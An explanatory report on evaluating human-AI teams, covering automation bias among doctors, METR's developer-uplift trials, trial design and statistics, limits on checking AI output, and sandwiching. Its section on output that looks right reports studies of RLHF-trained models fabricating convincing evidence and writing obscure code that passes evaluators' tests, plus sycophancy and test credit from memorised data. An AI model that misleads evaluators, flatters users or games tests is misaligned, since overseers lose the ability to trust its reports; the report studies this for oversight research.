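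The evidence from experts is less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they gave their own reading first, they wrongly revised it towards the AI's in 33.9%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a radiologist who saw the AI first might have chosen the same wrong category anyway. Still, radiologists often relied too much on the AI even after answering first.

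Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also cause under-reliance, because people may stick to an answer once they have given it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. The AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, so sticking to their own answers would have hurt their performance. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, all participants answered first, and those who saw only the AI's verdict rejected correct advice about 70% of the time.

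Asking people to approve the AI's work is a weaker safeguard than asking for their own answer. Islam and colleagues had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, try a literature review tool that paused several times for their approval. In a survey after about 15 minutes of use, 35% said they had high trust in its summaries without further human checking. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how many people approved work without reading it.

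### Explanations that people can check

Explanations could help people notice when an AI's reasons are bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI working alone only if they let the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and highlights the route it has found. Finding a route can take a long time, but a person can trace the highlighted one in seconds and see whether it goes through a wall. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. Knowing which words led an AI to call a hotel review fake, for example, doesn't tell the reader whether the review is fake. Even in the maze, the check can only prove that a route exists, because a mistake in the highlighted route doesn't rule out a different one.

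Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer:

| Explanation allowed checking | Results | Team beat both the person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, teams also did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld made these classifications after the results had come out, though, and whether an explanation allows checking is often a matter of degree.

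Some newer evidence complicates their argument. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong AI advice less often when heatmaps showed which parts of the mammogram had influenced the AI. The share of altered cases in which they followed it fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. Heatmaps may allow partial checking because they show radiologists where to look again, although they can't prove that a spot is cancer. The radiologists appear to have used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

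Schemmer and colleagues also tested highlighted words, a kind of explanation that Fok and Weld would expect to be of little use. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same (71.9% and 69.5%), so people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. However, the team was not significantly more accurate than people working alone, so the result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's claim about teams outperforming both members.

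Explanations can also make people less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people trusted the AI more when it gave an explanation, even a poor one. If the AI is much better than the person, this extra trust raises accuracy without improving the person's judgement. Explanations that look checkable can mislead people in the same way, as when the dermatologists thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer.

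### Confidence ratings and training

Showing people how confident the AI is may not help them decide when to follow it. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw a probability for every abnormality and still did worse when the AI was unsure. Raees and Papangelis also list displaying the AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

A rating from outside the AI may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a second randomized trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors again had six cases and optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors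 scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is closer to a second opinion than to a display of ChatGPT's own confidence, and Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the remedies that helped. Its task was probably easier here than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Other models may well catch a planted error, but they are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer. A mistaken red light could make doctors reject good advice.

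The doctors' overall scores don't show whether that happened. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that two remedies can improve accuracy equally even though one makes people overrule the AI more often and the other less often. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten decisions. One person can reach 80% by overruling it once, correctly, and another by overruling it five times and being right in three of those cases. The first person needs help spotting the AI's two remaining mistakes, while the second needs help recognising good advice.

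Training is harder to judge, because both of Qazi's trials included only trained doctors. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions beforehand, but this didn't prevent double counting. General training can teach people that an AI makes mistakes, but to know when to overrule a particular AI, they need to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Feedback on right and wrong answers could teach them this, as Berger and colleagues' re-analysis tentatively suggested.

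## How should a trial of a human-AI team be designed?

Each choice in a trial's design limits what the trial can show. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run into many of these limits in its trials of software developers.

The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

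In one trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they could not (interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. But the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to run trials instead of asking people how much AI helps them.

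### Which conditions to compare

The trial had two conditions, with and without access to AI, so it could test for augmentation, measured in hours. It could not have shown complementarity even if the developers had been faster with AI, because no AI did the same tasks alone. The Swedish mammography trial had the same gap. Leaving out other conditions leads to other mistakes:

| Missing condition | What people may wrongly conclude |
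|---|---|
| Person alone | The AI explains the team's good score, when the person would have scored as well unaided |
| AI alone | The person adds something, when the AI would have scored higher without them |
| Person with ordinary resources and a second attempt | The AI caused an improvement that a second look would have produced |
| Two people | An AI is the best partner, when a colleague would have helped more |

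The AI-alone condition also has to be a fair comparison. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, the researchers gave GPT-4 alone a prompt they had refined, while the doctors had to write their own. The doctors may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they rejected good advice or because they never got it. A further condition, in which doctors see GPT-4's answer to the researchers' prompt, would help to distinguish these explanations.

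Becker and colleagues let developers decide whether to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so their trial measured the effect of having access. If a tool saves its users 20% of their time but half the participants ignore it, such a trial will find a saving of about 10%. That is the right figure for a company deciding whether to buy the tool, but it understates what the tool does for those who use it. Dropping the non-users from the analysis doesn't solve this, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

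### Who takes part

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

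Some developers refused to join a METR study that would make them do half their work without AI. One who did join compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

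When participants choose which tasks to submit, a trial can miss most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, which saves 38% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR therefore thinks its raw results probably understate the benefit, though it can't tell by how much. Randomizing whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would stop them from picking tasks but would probably discourage more of them from taking part.

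Participants' skill with AI can also affect a trial's result. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run "human uplift studies", which are trials that compare people with and without AI. One interviewee pointed out that a complete novice may get little from a chatbot, yet benefit from the same chatbot after six months of practice. A trial with novices could therefore miss the tool's benefit to practised users. Researchers can measure AI skill when they recruit, balance it between the groups or train everyone first.

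A trial can also overstate the benefit of AI when people have come to depend on it. A LessWrong post, *cyborg evals*, argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before AI existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours by hand and four with AI. A new trial would find a fivefold speed-up, although the gain over the 2024 engineer is only twofold.

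### Keeping the conditions fixed and separate

Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. Otherwise, developers with AI might have split their work into smaller pieces and appeared to complete more of it. The researchers also recorded developers' screens to check that they followed the rules. Even so, the no-AI condition allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

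People in the control group can easily use AI in secret. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients usually can't get the drug themselves. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group will score 73%, and a real gain of 10 points will look like 7. Researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI sites, or let them admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay.

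Practice can distort the comparison in either direction. If everyone works alone first and with AI second, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of AI. Having half the participants start with AI balances this out, but they may then use what they learned from the AI on their later unaided tasks, which makes the AI look less useful. The developers' trial mixed the two conditions at random throughout, so ordinary practice affected both about equally. If people see the same case twice, a break in between helps them forget it. Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray study left at least two weeks.

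The AI itself may change during a trial. One interviewee designing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model refused far more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Participants who work before such an update use a different tool from those who work after it. One remedy Paskov and colleagues list is for AI companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

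A fixed model version will still be out of date when the results come out, as GPT-4 was when Everett and colleagues published their trial. Researchers can rerun an ordinary benchmark on a new model within hours, but they need new participants to repeat a human uplift study. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests keeping a standing set of 50 tasks and paying engineers to do them with each new model. At about an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field.

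METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a later pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

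This design doesn't ask anyone to work without AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand. But it measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, so comparing the 1.8 with the 19% slowdown doesn't show how much AI's benefit has grown. The 1.8 also comes from a single task, whose result a computer can time.

### Who scores the work

Participants in these trials nearly always know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Researchers can at least hide from graders which answers had AI help, as Goh and colleagues did, because graders who know may mark those answers up or down based on their opinion of AI.

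Even when the labels are hidden, an answer can show which condition it came from. AI-assisted answers tend to be longer, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a refusal to publish identified some of the supervised runs. The experts who determine the right answers should do so before seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise they may adopt some of the AI's mistakes, and the trial will score those mistakes as correct.

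The developers in METR's trials reported their own working time, and they knew whether they had used AI. In the first trial, the researchers could compare these reports with screen recordings. In the second trial, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran in the background, and they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Which outcome counts

Time is a useful outcome only if the quality of the work stays the same, because a team that finishes sooner but leaves out the tests isn't necessarily more productive. In the first trial, other programmers usually reviewed the code before it went into the project, which helped to keep standards up. Some developers in the second trial said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed when they used AI.

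AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

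Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on core work, where AI makes no difference, and 10 hours building dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 130 hours, so the speed-up is 3.25 times. But if the dashboards are worth no more than another 10 hours of core work, AI has added no value. The same problem affects a cheaper method used by METR (2026). A language model read 5,305 transcripts of METR staff's coding sessions and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across people, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound.

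Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this would imply for research as a whole. In the simplest version,

U = M^β

where U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a value near the middle of that range, 1.83, brings U down to about 2.1. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above two, but some METR colleagues disagree.

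Writing code faster may also just move the delay to review and revision. Data from 718 firms suggest that AI agents made programmers more productive at coding, but that firms' software output rose by less (Chen and Stratton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*). Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. A trial that stopped timing when the programmer finished writing would have missed this extra work.

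METR has tried to measure progress across a whole company, which is closer to what matters but gives up randomization. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

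For a doctor or a court, the most important outcome is often avoiding harm. Accuracy can be a poor measure of this when serious errors are rare, as they were among the debt claims. A trial can instead count the defects that people miss, or give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm. Researchers should fix these weights in advance, because otherwise they could choose the ones that favour their preferred result.

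### How many judgements a trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, comparing two accuracies p₁ and p₂ in separate groups takes about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements in each condition. To tell 88% from 90%, the sum in square brackets is 0.1056 + 0.09 = 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 3,800. To tell 68.9% from 69.3%, n is about 210,000. The difference is a fifth as large, which alone multiplies the number by 25, and accuracies nearer 50% also vary more by chance.

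Few trials of experts come close to these numbers. The law students with AI scored about one percentage point higher than the AI alone, 94% to 93%. Detecting a difference that small would take about 9,500 judgements per condition, but the study had 1,428. Detecting changes in rare harms also takes large samples. A fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per condition to detect, more than the whole Kenyan trial enrolled.

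The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person are usually correlated. Suppose 38 people in each condition make 100 judgements each, and the correlation between any two by the same person is 0.05. The 3,800 judgements in each condition are then as informative as about 640 independent ones (3,800 ÷ [1 + 99 × 0.05]). Recruiting more people therefore adds more information than collecting the same number of extra judgements from the same people.

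A paired design can reduce the numbers a great deal. Each item gets one answer under each condition, and the analysis uses only the items that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is the share of such items, the trial needs about

7.85 × d ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

items. Suppose AI help corrects 4% of answers and spoils 2%, raising accuracy from 88% to 90%. Then d is 6%, and about 1,200 items are enough. If the answers under the two conditions were unrelated, d would be nearly 20% and pairing would save nothing.

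Pairing, which tests two methods on the same items, helps most when the methods give the same answer on most items. If a routing rule raises accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3% and changes whether the answer is right on only 2% of items, a paired trial would need about 9,800 items to detect the gain, while an unpaired trial would need 210,000 per condition. But when people have to judge the same item twice, pairing introduces practice effects that separate groups avoid.

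A small trial can miss a real effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI has no effect. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners who had ChatGPT and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. It was too small to give a significant result, so it could not show that the chatbot was harmless. It was still useful for observing how people worked with the AI in a real laboratory.

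### Three proposals for wider testing

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research. The metrics include randomized comparisons of people and AI, which could use human-only, AI-only and mixed teams. If companies ran these comparisons for different kinds of research, they could learn whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

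Chan and colleagues concede that such trials take much more effort than staff surveys or automated tests. The human-only teams would also be hard to fill, given METR's experience with developers. Surveys avoid this problem, but people may report that AI sped them up when it slowed them down, as they did in METR's first trial. Progress in safety research is also harder to measure. A trial might show a large speed-up in producing safety papers without showing that any model had become safer. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, since each has different weaknesses.

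A company about to deploy an AI agent has a narrower question, which is how much human checking the agent needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test the agent together with an "oversight policy", a rule for when a person steps in. Their method, READY, has three steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of cases and score its work.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest oversight policy that makes the whole system reliable enough.
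3. Freeze that policy and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The last step prevents the overstatement that can arise when researchers choose a confidence threshold and score it on the same items, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, even though the two agents were almost equally accurate alone.

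READY's weakness is that whoever runs the test must supply a model of how reviewers perform. They can then replay the agent's saved work under different policies without asking a clinician to review anything, but the result depends on how accurate that model is. Real reviewers get tired, approve wrong answers and overrule right ones, so a policy that passes in the replay may fail in a hospital. A trial with real reviewers could check the model before anyone relies on it.

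Kulveit and colleagues want the AI field to make tests of human-AI teams a standard part of benchmarking, arguing that developers build AI to score well on benchmarks. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will fail. They would keep tests of the AI alone for quick screening, use simulated people to try out ways of working together, and save trials with real people mainly for systems close to deployment.

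Trials of human-AI teams can be expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers could share testing platforms, and that simulated people would make tests faster. But they admit that today's simulations underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. These factors are the most likely to affect whether a person catches an AI's mistake, so tests with simulated people could make a poor team look good.

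Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that researchers in human-computer interaction already know how to run such tests. They say the field's established measures of trust and mental effort rely on surveys or trained observers, which can't keep up with a leaderboard that receives hundreds of entries. Signals taken automatically from chat logs could keep up, but researchers would first have to show that these signals measure what they are meant to. Scores on a team benchmark would also rise as people became better at using AI, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a better model. Testing old and new models with the same people at the same time, as METR's pilot did with its two models, would help to separate improvements in the models from improvements in the users.

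## Why can evaluators not fully check what an AI produces?

To score a human-AI team, someone has to know which answers are right. Evaluators on hard tasks can go wrong because they lack the knowledge to judge the AI's work, they lack the time to go through it, the work looks better than it is, or the answer key is wrong. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. Extra time does little for someone who can't follow the argument, and even a patient expert will reject a right answer if they trust a faulty key.

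### Too little knowledge

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that an intelligent outsider could not find the answers by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for problems they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use the whole web and had more than 30 minutes per question on average.

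Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. If the non-experts guessed whenever they didn't know, their score of 34% means they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions.

Most reported AI scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and later models have scored much higher. So when a non-expert disagrees with a current model on one of these questions, the non-expert is probably wrong.

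GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, and judging someone else's answer can be easier. In Fok and Weld's maze example, anyone can check a highlighted route by tracing it. But a chemistry argument helps only an evaluator who knows enough chemistry to spot a bad step. Researchers can use this gap between experts and non-experts for sandwiching, in which they have non-experts judge answers with AI help and then check those judgements against experts' answers.

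Experts also lack the knowledge to check work outside their own specialty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from eleven areas of theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so no single person could check all of the model's work by redoing it.

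In medicine, OpenAI tested whether experts could still improve an AI's answers. Its HealthBench benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, developed with 262 doctors, and about 48,000 criteria for scoring the replies. GPT-4.1 scores replies against these criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI had some doctors write replies from scratch and others edit replies from its models.

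The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the replies of September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors writing alone scored lowest. With the models of April 2025, about seven months later, doctors' edits no longer made the replies significantly better, according to Digital Health Insights.

This could mean that the doctors couldn't see what was wrong with the newer replies, or that little was wrong with them by HealthBench's criteria. Doctors don't normally write chatbot-style replies, which may explain some of their low scores when working alone. The benchmark drew on doctors' expertise, so the result doesn't show that doctors in general can no longer recognise a good reply.

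Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main explanation. OpenAI gave doctors unlimited time and internet access on HealthBench Professional, a harder 2026 version of HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside a product for clinicians scored 59.0. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. But about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have lowered the models' scores.

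### Too little time

Suppose an AI writes a report containing 200 factual claims, and an evaluator needs five minutes on average to find and read the source for each one. Checking the whole report would take nearly 17 hours. The time per claim would vary, since a claim with a good link might take one minute and a claim that rests on a calculation might take an hour.

An evaluator with one hour can check 12 of a report's 200 claims. If six of the 200 are false and the evaluator picks 12 at random, there is a 69% chance that they will find none of the false ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would need to check 78 claims, which takes six and a half hours. Even then, they would find only two or three of the six on average.

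Many evaluators get far less than an hour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. That is nearly 4,000 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators of computer programs had ten minutes each. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had 34. Wen and colleagues point out that anonymous users who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute.

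Evaluators can use their time better by checking the claims that matter most or are most likely to be false. But they have to know which claims those are, and an AI's writing gives few clues when it is fluent about everything.

### Output that looks right

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then rewards the AI for answers the second model rates highly. An AI trained this way may learn to make its errors harder to see.

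Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models, one answering questions about stories and the other writing programs. They had 35 freelancers judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students judge the programs that the models produced before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
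|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Predicted judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own few tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easier to find.

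Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the opening of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the opening alone. The model that supplied the rewards saw none of the story. Under these conditions, training could hardly make the AI's answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing.

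Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version based on chatbot users' preferences, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they didn't re-run the other two versions or repeat the human study.

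Even after the re-examination, it remains true that people in the 2024 study approved more wrong outputs once the AI had been trained. This is evidence that evaluators can be much worse at judging one AI's mistakes than another's. But it is now unclear whether, and by how much, ordinary training on evaluators' approval makes an AI misleading in this way.

Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk exists, and say that training on feedback from a product's users has already caused the problem. Flattery is a related problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

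An AI can also be very persuasive when simply asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

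The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

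These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, but checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours. An AI can therefore produce claims faster than an evaluator can check them. Evaluators also probably can't judge accuracy by how much they feel they have learned, because in this study inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones.

However, the study doesn't show that an AI can talk a careful evaluator into approving a wrong answer. The participants were giving opinions on policy questions, which had no correct answer to score. Nobody asked them to check the claims or paid them to find mistakes, as Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to do. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a developer wouldn't normally do with an AI whose work is under review. An evaluator can also stop reading, look something up or ask for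 a shorter answer.

### Wrong answer keys

Evaluators can get around this by preparing the right answers in advance, so that marking only requires a comparison. But the people who write answer keys make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more of their physics problems wrong than it actually had. Consulting the experts who had supplied those problems revealed subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

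Older physics benchmarks have far more of these errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine AI answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from existing exercises, the AI was at fault in only four of 152 cases. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or marking. One automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.

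Tests of computer programs can be wrong in the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and an AI gets credit for a problem only if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

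In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so correct code that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that were not in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

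The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were seriously flawed, not counting any flaws in the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Three developers had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release to remove faults like these.

Errors in a key matter more as AI approaches a perfect score. Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of the items, and the AI is truly right on a share a of all items, whether or not the key is wrong. Suppose also that the AI's answers never match a wrong key. Then

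score = a × (1 − e)

share of marked errors that are really right answers = a × e ÷ [1 − a × (1 − e)]

With errors in 5% of the key, the results are:

| AI's true accuracy | AI's score | Marked errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |

The faulty answer key hardly matters for the weakest AI, because nearly every answer marked wrong really is wrong. But most of the strongest AI's apparent mistakes are errors in the key, so a developer who studied them to improve the AI would mostly be trying to fix right answers. Human evaluators who correctly approve those answers are also marked wrong.

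A faulty key can even put the worse AI ahead. An AI that is right about everything scores 95% on this key, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the key scores 100%. Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, including a setting that the tests required but the task didn't clearly ask for, so it got credit for what it had seen in training.

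Re-checking the answer key helps, but reviewers tend to look only where a strong AI disagrees with it. OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, and on four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. Such audits find right answers that the key rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted, so they can only raise the AI's score. Reviewers could correct for this by also checking a random sample of the answers marked right.

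## How can a way of judging be tested when the judges do not know the answer?

Suppose a company wants people without medical training to judge an AI's medical advice by cross-examining the AI. To measure how often this works, someone has to know which advice was good. But the company wants to use the method on questions that even doctors can't answer, where nobody could check the results. It therefore has to test the method on questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judges, and then decide how far the result carries over to harder questions.

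### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal for such an experiment is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task that the AI could do better than most people but not as well as experts.
2. They recruit non-experts, who understand the aim but can't reliably do the task or check it unaided. These people may question the AI or retrain it, but they get no help from experts, not even from anything experts have written.
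3. The non-experts refine their method until they are convinced that the AI performs the task reliably.
4. Only then do the experts look. They compare the result with what the same AI achieves under their own supervision.
5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment. They are looking for a method that works the first time, before any expert has commented, because on the hardest tasks no expert could comment.

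In the third step, which is easy to overlook, non-experts have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough, and they may stop too early.

Bowman and colleagues' own 2022 experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the AI but not retrain it, and published answer keys took the place of the experts. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question. This encouraged participants to experiment, but it meant they never had to decide without feedback whether their method worked.

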